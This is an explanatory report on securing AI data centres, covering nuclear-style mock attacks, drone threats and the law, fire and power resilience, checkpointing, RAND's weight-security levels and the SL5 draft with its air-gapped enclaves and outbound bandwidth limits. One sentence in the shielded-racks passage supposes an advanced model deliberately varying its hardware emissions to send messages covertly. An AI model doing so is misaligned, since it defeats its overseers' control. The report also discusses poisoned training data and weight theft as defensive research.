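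The public wording of the US design basis threat for reactors, in eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed. They may come in several groups through several entrances, with automatic weapons, explosives, vehicles and active help from an insider. The threat also includes vehicle bombs on land and water, an internal threat and cyber attack. The text doesn't specify the number of attackers. In the 1990s the number was three, according to Nuclear Engineering International, helped by one insider who supplied information but took no part in the attack. It had barely changed since the 1970s because officials assumed that intelligence agencies would notice any larger conspiracy. The attacks of 11 September 2001, carried out by 19 hijackers, showed that this assumption was weak. A design basis threat is a judgement about what to defend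 against, and a site that meets it may still be unable to stop a larger force.

### Mock attacks

The NRC has staged mock attacks on nuclear plants since 1991 and, after 2001, began visiting each plant every three years instead of every eight. Its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how these "force-on-force" inspections worked in 2025. Inspectors first walked the site, studied the guards' positions and played out attacks on a model of the plant. They then wrote scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command. In the second phase, a mock attacking force tried to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel, using electronic equipment in place of live weapons. A separate shift of guards kept protecting the real plant.

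In 2025 the NRC completed 33 exercises in 18 inspections, one of them at a nuclear fuel plant. It rated 30 effective, two ineffective and one marginal, meaning that the guards lost part of the target set but not all of it. It cancelled three more, two because of bad weather and one because of a lapse in government funding. In 2023 the NRC rated 33 of 35 exercises effective. From 2018 to 2025 it rated eight exercises ineffective, never more than two in a year.

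These are good results, but a success rate of about 91% in 2025 does not mean a plant would defeat 91% of real attacks, because the guards know an exercise is under way and the attackers stay within the design basis threat. Two exercises every three years are also too few to judge any one plant well. A site whose true effectiveness was 0.7 would pass two in a row about half the time.

The NRC is giving up its leading role in these exercises. Its commissioners decided that plants should have more say in the scenarios and that the agency should treat outcomes as lessons (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). After the inspection cycle that ends in 2028, the plant will conduct a single exercise while NRC staff watch, though the agency will still choose the target. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told Nuclear News that plants know their own buildings best, which will make the scenarios more realistic,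 and that dropping labels such as "ineffective" will end a win-or-lose mentality (*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026). A safety advocate cited in Oil & Gas 360's *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants* called the change a failure of the government's responsibility to protect Americans.

Groom may well be right that guards learn more when nobody is scoring them. But a plant's owner benefits from an easy scenario, and without the labels, outsiders no longer get a yearly count of failures. An AI company that wrote, staged and judged its own mock attacks would have the same difficulty convincing others that its site was secure.

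### Applying the method to an AI campus

A reactor site changes slowly, while a large AI campus may have server halls running next to others under construction. Thousands of builders enter and leave, and trucks bring racks, transformers and pipes every day. The simplest way to handle this in a path analysis is to treat the construction area as outside the site. The construction area then needs its own gate and a monitored barrier between it and the working halls. When a new hall is ready, the analyst has to recalculate the paths before the barrier moves.

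Entry checks are hard to scale. Whitehead and colleagues judge them by how many people they admit per hour, how often they let in an impostor, and how often they reject someone who should be there. If 3,000 workers arrive for a shift and each check takes 12 seconds, one lane would need ten hours, so admitting everyone within an hour takes ten lanes. If the system wrongly rejects 1%, 30 people need a second check every morning. Site managers will be tempted to loosen the checks, which lets in more impostors. Deliveries cause similar pressure, which an owner can relieve with a receiving building at the edge of the site, where staff inspect crates and move them onto the site's own vehicles.

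Contractors with valid badges can also weaken detection unintentionally. Their work sets off sensors, and guards who see people in the plant rooms all day come to see this as normal. A detection probability measured on a quiet night may be far too high for a weekday afternoon.

The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the British government's adviser on physical security, recommends different approaches for different attackers. In *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023), NPSA advises owners to deter, detect and delay forcible attacks, much like Sandia's method with deterrence added. Whitehead and colleagues leave deterrence out of their analysis because it is hard to measure, and warn owners not to take the absence of attacks as proof of deterrence. Both positions are reasonable, because a visibly strong site probably deters some attackers, but nobody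 can say how many.

To stop spies, NPSA recommends putting barriers, access control and detection as close to the asset as possible and relying on detection more than delay. Detection largely defeats a spy who wants to go unnoticed. NPSA also lists parts of a data centre that owners tend to forget, including large air ducts, covers over cable chambers, and the "meet-me rooms" where outside telecommunications networks connect to the building. It advises owners to keep design details off public planning websites and to run the building management system, which controls cooling and power, from a secure area.

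A campus may depend on equipment outside its fence, such as a utility's electrical substation. An analyst assessing the risk of outages has to include the substation as a target, and if the campus cannot run without it, the whole site scores no better than the substation does. Guards who are several minutes away and have no authority over the land will interrupt few attacks there. Some operators have begun building their own substations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). An operator that owns its substation can extend the fence and sensors around it. A second supply by another route would also help, because an attacker would have to disable both.

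### Private guards and local police

Salute, which serves many data centre operators, supplies guards and security technology from the start of construction, and Bloomberg Government reported a surge of inquiries after the March attacks in the Gulf. The outlet also found that owners largely set their own physical security requirements. Some former officials, lawyers and people in the industry told it that data centres should perhaps move closer to the security standard of nuclear plants.

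The two differ most in their response. Whitehead and colleagues give an illustrative timetable for a nuclear site in which guards at the entrance meet the attacker at once, a five-person response team arrives after three minutes, and four local police officers arrive after 30. If the server hall in the worked example depended on those police officers, no sensor would detect an attacker early enough for them to arrive in time, and the hall's protection would have an effectiveness of zero. The owner would need barriers behind the building door that add about 25 minutes of delay to make the door the critical detection point again.

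Unarmed guards can confirm an alarm, direct the police and stop a trespasser, but they are unlikely to defeat an armed group. In many places private guards have little more legal power to use force than any other citizen. An owner who expects armed attackers therefore has to pay for an armed team with clear legal authority, build barriers that delay attackers for much longer, or reach an agreement with the police that shortens their 30-minute response time.

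Local police may not be ready for that role. *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, an opinion article in Police1 by a veteran of policing and national security, notes that a company with sites in several states may depend on a department with only a few available officers. The company's security plan may not cover who lets the police in at night, or what happens when investigators want to preserve evidence and engineers want to restore service. Mike Chapman, the sheriff of Loudoun County in Virginia, which has a large concentration of data centres, says in the article that operators and public agencies should agree on basic responsibilities and then test them, including whether a dispatcher can reach the right person at 2 a.m. Such a test costs far less than a mock attack, and it measures the response time that the rest of the calculation depends on.

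### Attackers who don't have to get in

The model doesn't work for an insider, because he can start anywhere on the path. A technician with a valid badge for the server hall passes all three sensors in the example without raising an alarm, and he can spread the work over weeks, so the guards have no fixed time in which they must respond. Sandia's course calls for a separate analysis of what each kind of employee knows, can reach and is authorized to do. Measures such as vetting and two-person rules matter more here than fences. A thief who copies weights over a network may never come near the site.

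In a stand-off attack, the attacker does damage from a distance. If the weapon has a range of a few hundred metres, the designer can treat everywhere within that range as part of the target and try to detect the attacker before he gets there. This soon becomes impractical as the range grows, and it is hopeless against a drone or missile launched from another country. The NRC's revised design basis threat covered attacks by land, water and internet but not by air, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*. Brian Levine, a former US cybercrime prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that data centres can do very little to protect themselves from a bomb dropped by a fighter jet. A site could therefore score 0.99 on Sandia's formula and have no protection against air strikes like those of 2026.

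## How can a cluster survive drones, fire and the loss of power or cooling?

An owner who cannot stop an attack from the air can still limit how much it destroys and how long the repairs take. Engineers call the share of time for which a system works its availability:

availability = average time between outages ÷ (average time between outages + average repair time)

A server hall that runs for ten years between disasters and then takes 22 months to rebuild, as long as the first buildings at New Carlisle took to build, is available 85% of the time (120 ÷ 142 months). If the owner limits the damage and keeps enough spares to repair the hall in three months, availability rises to 98%, even though disasters are just as frequent.

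### Why minor damage can stop a whole site

Power reaches a chip from the grid through a chain of equipment, ending in small converters that reduce the voltage to about one volt. If any stage fails, the chip stops. If a chain has five stages that fail independently and each works 99.9% of the time, the chip has power 0.999⁵ ≈ 99.5% of the time and is without it for about 44 hours a year.

A cooling failure leaves little time to react. Suppose a rack gives off 100 kilowatts and its pump stops with 100 litres of water in the pipes. It takes about 4.2 kilojoules to warm a litre of water by one degree Celsius, so the water warms by 0.24 degrees a second, or 20 degrees in under a minute and a half. Chips slow down or switch themselves off before they overheat, so a cooling failure usually causes an outage rather than ruining the hall. Large chillers can take several minutes to restart after a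 power cut, so designers often run the pumps from batteries and keep a tank of cold water to use in the meantime.

Building controls operate the pumps, valves and switchgear. If the controls fail, undamaged equipment may stop or run unmonitored unless staff can operate it by hand. Losing the optical fibres that leave the site cuts off customers and prevents the operator from copying its files to other sites, although a training run may be able to continue. Damage to the fibres between racks can stop the run.

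Much of the supporting equipment is also easier to reach than the chips. JIATF 401's *Physical Protection of Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a guide from a US military task force on small drones, notes that substations, backup generators, pumps and their controls often stand outdoors or in lightly protected structures.

The effect of losing some machines depends on what they were doing. One failed GPU can halt an entire training run, according to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling the performance of training clusters. A cluster that answers customers' requests usually runs many separate copies of the model, so losing a tenth of its machines reduces its capacity by roughly a tenth.

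### Distance, screens and hardened rooms

Blast pressure and heat fall steeply with distance. If a designer leaves space between two transformers, or builds a fire wall between them, one explosion or oil fire is less likely to destroy both. Land is cheap compared with chips, but a cluster's accelerators have to stay close together to exchange data quickly, so spacing is more practical for the supporting equipment than for the server halls. Spacing also gives little protection against an attacker who has a drone for each target.

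To screen equipment from view, JIATF 401 recommends temporary walls, visual clutter, decoys and covers. Its guidance includes a photograph of tents hiding a data centre's backup generators. Screens can make it harder for a drone operator to see which equipment is most important, but they cannot hide the site itself, since Epoch AI estimates the power of the largest sites from satellite images.

The guide also suggests nets or tensioned cables above power equipment, and concrete walls or hardened roofs around critical systems. It calls many of its measures modest in cost but gives no prices. Nets can stop a small consumer drone or make it fly a riskier route, but they are unlikely to stop the larger military drones that carry tens of kilograms of explosive.

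Concrete and earth protect better, but a gigawatt site has to release almost a gigawatt of heat. Even if the owner put every server underground, the cooling towers or fans would still need outside air, as would the generators. An underground hall also needs protection against flooding. Hardened rooms make more sense for small things that are hard to replace or do without, such as the control room, the central network equipment and the storage that holds checkpoints.

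### Fire, smoke and water

Fire compartments are rooms whose walls, floors and doors resist fire for a set time, often one or two hours. They keep a fire in one hall while people escape and firefighters arrive. They fail if someone props a door open or leaves a gap around a new cable, and both are likely on a site under constant construction. A blast can also break the walls. Batteries need their own compartment because lithium-ion cells can burn fiercely and reignite. The Daejeon fire started in a lithium-ion cell.

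Each compartment also needs its own electrical cut-off, since the lack of a single cut-off switch slowed firefighters in Strasbourg. If an owner can quickly cut all power to one hall and prove to the fire service that it is off, the other halls may be able to keep running.

Sprinklers can ruin machines that the fire would not have damaged, as happened at Amazon's sites. A common compromise is to keep the pipes dry until a detector senses smoke or heat, and to release water only from the sprinkler heads that get hot. Extinguishing gas leaves no water, but it works only in a sealed room, so it is unreliable after a blast.

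Smoke travels further than flames, and UA.News relayed an unconfirmed claim that outside-air cooling drew soot into Yandex's servers. In a closed cooling loop, liquid circulates through sealed pipes and transfers its heat to a separate outdoor circuit, so outside air never touches the chips. Most liquid-cooled servers still have some air-cooled parts, so the building has to recirculate and filter its air. Finer filters catch more soot but restrict airflow more and clog sooner. Closing the air intakes automatically when smoke is detected helps, but operators may then have to reduce the computing load. Closed loops still depend on outdoor fans, pumps and electricity.

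### Power feeds, spare transformers and generators

A second power feed protects against a failed cable or transformer, but not against a regional blackout. Suppose each of two feeds is out of service 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are out 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. If one failure in ten disables both at once, both are out a little over 0.1% of the time, or more than nine hours a year. Two feeds in the same trench, or through the same substation, therefore protect a cluster much less than two on separate routes.

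Large transformers are built to order, and delivery can take years. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), an article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, warns that a shortage of transformer steel or copper would slow civilian data centres and military networks at the same time. A large spare typically costs millions of dollars. Idling the whole New Carlisle site costs $21 million a day, so a year without a transformer that feeds a tenth of it would waste about $770 million of equipment. A spare has to match the voltage and layout of the transformer it replaces, so an owner saves money by using one design throughout. It also has to be stored far enough away to survive whatever destroys the original, and the owner needs a way to move it, since it may weigh hundreds of tonnes.

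Backup generators can replace grid power until their fuel runs out. A diesel generator produces roughly four kilowatt-hours per litre, so running a 1,000 MW site for a day would take about six million litres, or some 170 road tankers. Few owners would plan for that, but a smaller set of generators can keep the cooling, controls, storage and security systems working while the accelerators stand idle. Gas-fired plants don't need fuel delivered by road, but they depend on a pipeline. Services that customers need at all hours justify more backup power than training does, since a training run can pause.

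### Saving the training run

Checkpoints let a training run pause without losing much work, and how often to save them depends on how often the hardware fails. *Checkmate* (2025), a paper on faster checkpointing, uses the failure rate Meta reported from training Llama 3, 2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per GPU-hour. At that rate a single GPU runs for nearly six years between failures, but a cluster of 16,384 has a failure about every three hours. *GoCkpt* (2025) gives the same three-hour average for the 54-day Llama 3 run. It also mentions a run that restarted more than 105 times, for reasons including overheating and power outages, and never went longer than 2.8 days without an interruption.

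Saving more often reduces the work a failure destroys but takes more time away from training. If T is the interval between saves, δ the time a save takes and M the average time between failures, then

share of time lost ≈ δ/T + T/(2M)

The second term assumes that failures occur, on average, halfway through an interval. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the Young/Daly formula, T = √(2δM). The formula works best when T is much shorter than M.

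Suppose a cluster of 16,384 accelerators has a failure every three hours, and each save stops training for one minute (an invented figure). The cluster has about 393,000 accelerator-hours available each day.

| Save interval | Hours spent saving, per day | Hours of work repeated, per day | Total lost | Share of capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 min | 78,600 | 5,500 | 84,100 | 21% |
| 10 min | 39,300 | 10,900 | 50,200 | 13% |
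| 20 min | 19,700 | 21,800 | 41,500 | 11% |
| 30 min | 13,100 | 32,800 | 45,900 | 12% |
| 60 min | 6,600 | 65,500 | 72,100 | 18% |

The formula gives an optimum of 19 minutes, but any interval from 10 to 30 minutes results in nearly the same loss. Making saves faster helps more than fine-tuning the interval. If a save took ten seconds, the smallest possible loss would fall from 11% to about 4%.

Measurements from a real cluster roughly support the halfway assumption. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analysed training on 504 GPUs, with 23 abnormal stops in 1,294 hours. In one stage, saves were 2.2 hours apart, so the formula predicts an average loss of 1.1 hours. The measured average across all the stops was 0.98 hours. Individual losses ranged from a few minutes, when operators stopped a run just after a save, to two to three hours in some unexpected failures.

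Restarting also takes time, however often the operator saves. According to *FFTrainer* (2025), the machines have to re-establish their network connections, which can take 1,000 seconds with 2,048 GPUs, and each machine has to reload hundreds of gigabytes. With a failure every three hours, 1,000 seconds per restart would waste another 9% of the cluster's time. Better methods can recover some of the lost time. In a simulation with a failure every half hour, *LayerCheck* (2026) kept 92.3% of the time for useful training, compared with 84.5% for an older system called GEMINI. The simulation's timings came from a model with 7 billion weights, so the advantage may differ for a frontier model.

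The fastest saves go to the memory of nearby machines, which a fire that destroyed the building would also destroy. Only a copy elsewhere protects against the loss of a site, but the operator can make these copies much less often. If the operator in the example sent one away each day, a disaster would destroy an average of 12 hours' work, or about 197,000 accelerator-hours, which is as much as routine failures waste every five days. A full checkpoint with common training methods takes about 14 bytes per weight, so a checkpoint of a trillion-weight model is 14 terabytes, which a link of 100 gigabits per second can carry in about 20 minutes. The operator should make sure that no single administrator can delete both copies, and should test that the distant one loads.

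Recovering from a failure can require replacing machines as well as restoring the saved state. *GoCkpt* cites data from Alibaba in which a restart fixed 73% of failures. In other cases, the operator may have to swap in a spare machine before the run can resume. If the whole building is lost, the run has to move to another cluster. That cluster needs enough memory to hold the model, and its software must be able to divide the saved state among a different number of chips. Moving to another make of accelerator may mean rewriting low-level code, so an owner that plans to rent emergency capacity should test the move beforehand.

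### From detecting a drone to stopping it

Counter-drone systems have to detect an object, track it, identify it as a threat and then stop it. *The 5 biggest changes making drones harder to defeat*, an article by MAG Aerospace, which has a commercial interest in the subject, describes systems that combine radar, cameras and tracking tools. Radar can detect a drone that sends no signals but may misidentify it as a bird. Cameras help to tell the two apart, though they work poorly in fog. Radio scanners can identify some drones from their control signals and sometimes locate the pilot, but they can't detect a drone that transmits nothing.

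A drone leaves less time to respond than an intruder on foot, because a fence doesn't delay it. At 15 metres per second, a small drone covers two kilometres in a little over two minutes. At 50 metres per second, it takes 40 seconds. Police who are 30 minutes away can only investigate afterwards. Anyone who is going to stop the drone has to be on site already, with working equipment and permission to use it.

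Jamming blocks the radio link between a drone and its pilot, or the satellite signals the drone uses to navigate. It does not work on drones steered through a fibre-optic cable or on those that navigate without outside signals. Jamming can also disrupt the radar, communications and GPS of passing airliners, according to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026). Other systems take over the drone's controls or destroy it with lasers, gunfire or another drone. ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026) reports that a San Francisco start-up is developing autonomous interceptors for data centres, airports and power grids. Interception has to happen some distance from the site, because a drone shot down overhead may fall on a transformer.

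Looking for the drone's pilot is a cheaper defence. JIATF 401 says that pilots of most commercial drones probably operate from one to three miles away. It advises security staff to patrol beyond the fence and learn to recognise people with controllers or unusual antennas. This would help against a local saboteur but not against a drone launched from another country.

### Who may disable a drone over a private site

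In the United States, a data centre's owner generally may not jam, hack or destroy a drone. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that doing so can break federal laws on communications, computer misuse and aircraft. Congress has exempted the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security since 2018. The SAFER SKIES Act, signed in December 2025, extended similar powers to state and local police and prison agencies if their officers complete federal training. Only officers and employees can qualify, not contractors, so a local force could not lend its powers to a data centre's private guards.

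Even detecting drones carries some legal risk. IT Brew's *Drones are introducing “three-dimensional” security risks* (2026) quotes an Accenture security specialist who recommends radio scanning to companies and says they can "listen to their drones". But the Congressional Research Service notes that intercepting a drone's communications may fall under wiretap laws, even for police. An owner can avoid much of this risk by using radar, cameras and receivers for Remote ID, the identification signal that most registered drones must broadcast.

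The law allows police to protect a cluster from drones, but such protection is scarce. A critical infrastructure site can get a standing plan of up to 365 days for police counter-drone operations, and officers who switch on a system to disable drones must tell aviation authorities within five minutes. By 1 July 2026, the FBI's training centre had trained only 61 officers from 46 of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies, and had given priority to World Cup cities. The mobile industry's trade group has asked regulators to reconsider the radio permissions that support the new police powers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026).

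Owners may eventually get more legal authority to stop drones. Congress.wiki's *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026) summarises a Senate bill from April 2026 that would let certified owners or security staff at designated high-risk sites disrupt threatening drones until 2031. This would allow a faster response, but many more people near airports would have jammers.

A rule that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2026) proposed in May would do less: owners of critical sites could ask the FAA to restrict drone flights overhead, but would gain no right to detect or disable drones. The main benefit would be that law-abiding pilots stay away, making the remaining flights more suspicious. The FAA estimates a total cost of $21 million to $31 million a year if about 9,000 sites took part, or roughly $2,300 to $3,400 each. Applicants would already need access controls and equipment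 to receive Remote ID signals, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes New Regulation to Enable Companies to Request Drone Flight Restrictions* (2026). They would also have to show that losing the site would do serious regional or national damage. That may be hard for a cluster that only trains models, because interrupting a training run doesn't stop hospitals or banks from working.

At the end of 2025, British law gave private owners no general power to bring down drones either. The Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021 lets police order a pilot to land a drone, and police can get authorisation to interfere with one used for certain offences. An owner who jams a drone risks prosecution under the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006, and shooting it down could break aviation and criminal damage laws. In October 2025 the defence secretary announced plans to let the armed forces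 shoot down drones over military bases, which would not help a commercial data centre.

The European Union has common rules for flying drones and lets member states restrict flights over sensitive sites. Each state decides who may use force against a drone, and has usually reserved that power for police, the armed forces or other public bodies. In October 2025, Germany's cabinet approved a bill to let the federal police shoot drones down. Several governments were changing their laws, so an owner needs to ask each country where it has a site who may use force against a drone there.

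### How much should the owner do?

Only the state may shoot, so there is a case for leaving the whole defence to it. In CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, written after the March strikes, Emily Harding argues that technology companies have neither air defences nor intelligence agencies. She notes that on 11 March an Iranian outlet listed 29 sites of seven American companies as targets. Harding wants Washington to treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States, to share intelligence with them faster and to consider acting as a backup insurer for acts of war.

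This argument is persuasive for missiles and large military drones, which no company can lawfully or cheaply intercept. Deterrence does nothing about an electrical fire, though, and it is weaker against individuals. Stein (2026), in *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure*, recalls that in 2024 the FBI stopped a man in Tennessee who planned to attack a substation with an explosive drone. Stein, an investor, argues that owners comparing designs should count the possible cost of attacks as well as the cost of building and running a site.

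By that calculation, hardening is often worth the money, but only up to a point. Suppose compartments and spares would shorten an outage at New Carlisle from 90 days to 30. At $21 million a day, the owner would save $1.26 billion in each such outage. If the chance of one is 1% a year, the measures are worth up to $12.6 million a year to the owner, and if it is 0.1%, about $1.3 million. For $12.6 million a year, the owner could buy spare transformers and better fire walls, but could not put a gigawatt of servers underground.

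The state has reasons to want more protection than this, because a site's failure also harms others. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for a federal framework that would update data centre security while removing barriers to construction. Public money could pay for protection that the owner's losses alone don't justify. But if the government insured owners against war unconditionally, they would have less reason to protect themselves, so it should first require basic measures such as fire compartments, separate power feeds and tested off-site copies.

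## How can model weights be kept from leaving the building?

Defenders limit who and what can reach the weights, and how quickly data can leave the rooms that hold them. Other physical defenses leave these gaps, since a fence does not stop an employee or a hacker, and spare transformers and fire walls do not prevent theft.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for rating the protection of model weights comes from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from password guessing to a military takeover of the site. With the experts' help, they estimated which attackers could carry out each one. A system's security level indicates which class of attacker it can probably stop, and each level includes every measure from the levels below.

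| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs, basic encryption, an ordinary cloud provider's building security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded buildings, visitor logs, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, searches for hidden devices, two independent layers of security |
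| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights in use, no personal devices nearby, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely separate network, supervision of everyone who enters, highly trusted suppliers, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

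RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop the attackers that level is meant to stop, but says only that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL4, the defender stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at critical points, because an intruder with administrator privileges can change a software setting but cannot remotely change how a circuit works.

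Extra layers of security, like duplicate power feeds, help much less if they can fail together. If each layer independently stopped nine attempts in ten, four layers would let through one attempt in 10,000, and eight would let through one in 100 million. But if one attempt in 1,000 exploited a flaw that all the layers shared, such as a common administrator account, about one in 1,000 would get through whether there were four layers or eight.

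The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The measures for the higher levels therefore rest on informed opinion, and nobody has publicly shown that they work. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

### Which level do the leading developers meet?

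It is hard for outsiders to tell which security level the leading laboratories have reached. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most were finishing SL2 or moving towards a solid SL3, while a few had perhaps begun on SL4 and some were much further behind. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, an industry group, but she presented this as her own estimate and noted that the information was not public. The estimate is also too old to show where the companies stood in late 2026. A later RAND report on protecting research secrets says only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels.

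In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger protection for its weights, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access. It aimed these measures mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. RAND's SL3 assumes a similar attacker, but Anthropic did not claim to meet RAND's full list of measures for that level.

If a company claims to meet a security level, outsiders have no standard test for checking the claim. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company that fully meets SL2 must have had outside reviews, and one at SL3 must also have let an elite external team attack its systems, but the company can keep the results private. Auditors may soon have more guidance. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, scheduled a talk on a RAND standard for SL3 at a workshop in July. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026),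 a draft from the same month, looks for gaps in the security of AI data centres and makes basic recommendations.

### The attacker in the SL5 draft

In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force developed RAND's top security level into a much more detailed preliminary standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge working for years and spending up to $1 billion. The attackers can also use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

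A billion dollars is less than 3% of what the New Carlisle site has cost so far, so a state that could not afford such a site might still be able to afford the theft. The attacker may spend even less because, as RAND points out, states reuse their hacking tools, which makes one more operation much cheaper than building the capability from nothing.

The draft is mainly for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. Such a laboratory might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could accept restrictions that would make a public service unworkable. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect the weights, the research software, and the models' inputs and outputs, since an attacker can poison the inputs or train an imitation model on the outputs.

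According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the taskforce wants American laboratories to be able to switch to Security Level 5 within three to six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, who do not necessarily endorse all of it.

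### Sealed rooms and shielded racks

Every machine on the protected network, and every place where staff can use it, must be in a "Red Zone", a sealed area built to the rules that American intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive information. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that also blocks sound, and there are no windows unless a safety code requires them. Staff enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind them. They may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. An office in San Francisco that connects to the network must meet the same rules as the data centre.

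Many rooms of this kind are offices, but a large server hall has to release megawatts of heat, so it needs much bigger openings for pipes, cables and perhaps air. None of these openings may compromise the barrier. The draft does not settle how far separate Red Zones may share power, cooling and fire-suppression systems.

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals and draws power in patterns that depend on what it is doing. A spy with a sensitive receiver may be able to recover information from them. Countermeasures, known as TEMPEST, include metal shielding around the room and equipment that smooths the power supply. Machines that process the weights also need shielded racks. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend these racks because an advanced model might deliberately vary its machines' emissions to send messages.

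The racks have to weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. In open space, signal power falls with the square of distance, so this would shorten the range at which a receiver could detect a signal by a factor of roughly 100,000, for example from a kilometre to a centimetre. The task force has not determined whether a cheaper, weaker shield would be enough.

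Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is in the open, and within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. A working cluster is closer to the first case, because the servers must hold the weights in memory to run the model. A five-minute response is fast enough only if the barriers delay an intruder for longer than that.

### Weight enclaves

The whole SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Within it, the machines that use the weights directly, for training, fine-tuning and answering requests, are in smaller isolated networks called weight enclaves. Other machines can send approved code and requests to an enclave and receive answers, but they cannot read the weights.

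Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave. The signature lets a machine check that nobody has altered the code since its approval. Engineers cannot write and run new programs directly in the enclave, and code that AI models write for experiments runs outside it, on machines with limited privileges. Researchers therefore have to wait for tests and approval before trying even a small change to the code that handles the weights, which in many companies would be a big change from normal work.

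New data enters through a separate staging area, where software screens it for material that could corrupt a model or trick it into harmful actions. People then review what the software flags. If the software examined 10 billion documents and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, reviewers would have a million harmless documents to check, which would take one person about eight years of work at one minute each. Thiergart and colleagues allow reviewers to check a sample, and admit that current screening is not good enough to stop a sophisticated attacker.

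Protected sites can connect through encrypted links. Each link uses two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The task force is unsure whether even this would protect a long-distance link against a leading state. A device that fails should block traffic rather than let it through unencrypted, so each link needs spare devices to avoid an outage.

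Each enclave must fit in one facility, and two enclaves must not connect directly over a network. Large data transfers between them go on encrypted disks, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

### How a bandwidth limit slows a thief

The last barrier around an enclave is a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Its purpose is to keep the weights in even if an intruder has taken over the software and nobody has noticed. The time a thief needs is

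time = size of the file in bits ÷ outgoing bits per second

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Sending it at 1 megabit per second takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. On a link of 100 gigabits per second, like the one used earlier to copy a checkpoint to a distant site, it would take 80 seconds.

The operator also needs to get useful work out of the building. If each agent writes 50 tokens (pieces of words) a second and each token is four bytes, its text uses 1,600 bits per second.

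| Outbound limit | Time for 1 terabyte to leave | Agents whose text fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 megabit/s | 93 days | 625 |
| 10 megabits/s | 9.3 days | 6,250 |
| 100 megabits/s | 22 hours | 62,500 |
| 1,000 megabits/s | 2.2 hours | 625,000 |

A fleet of 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic reported on its most-used internal platform, would need 48 megabits per second to send out its text. At that rate, a thief could send out a terabyte in 46 hours. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the models' intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the results. If the results were a tenth of the text, the fleet would need 4.8 megabits per second, and stealing a terabyte would take 19 days.

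The draft sets no figure for the limit, because the right one depends on the model's size and how quickly the operator would notice a theft. If staff check the outgoing traffic thoroughly once a week, they would have many chances to catch a theft that takes 93 days, but possibly none to catch one that takes 22 hours. The calculation should also use the smallest copy worth stealing. Engineers can often store each weight in half a byte with some loss of quality, which would halve every time in the table.

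The limit on outbound data works only if it covers every way out of the building. A terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and someone who carries a full one out in ten minutes moves data at about 13 gigabits per second. This is one reason for the ban on personal devices and the checks at the door.

Small secrets are much harder to keep in than model weights. Thiergart notes that a valuable research method can be a few lines of code, and mentions a Google engineer accused of taking more than 500 documents on chip design. If each document were one megabyte, sending them all over a 1-megabit-per-second link would take little more than an hour. The later RAND report therefore proposes a separate set of five levels for research insights and lists 44 ways to steal them.

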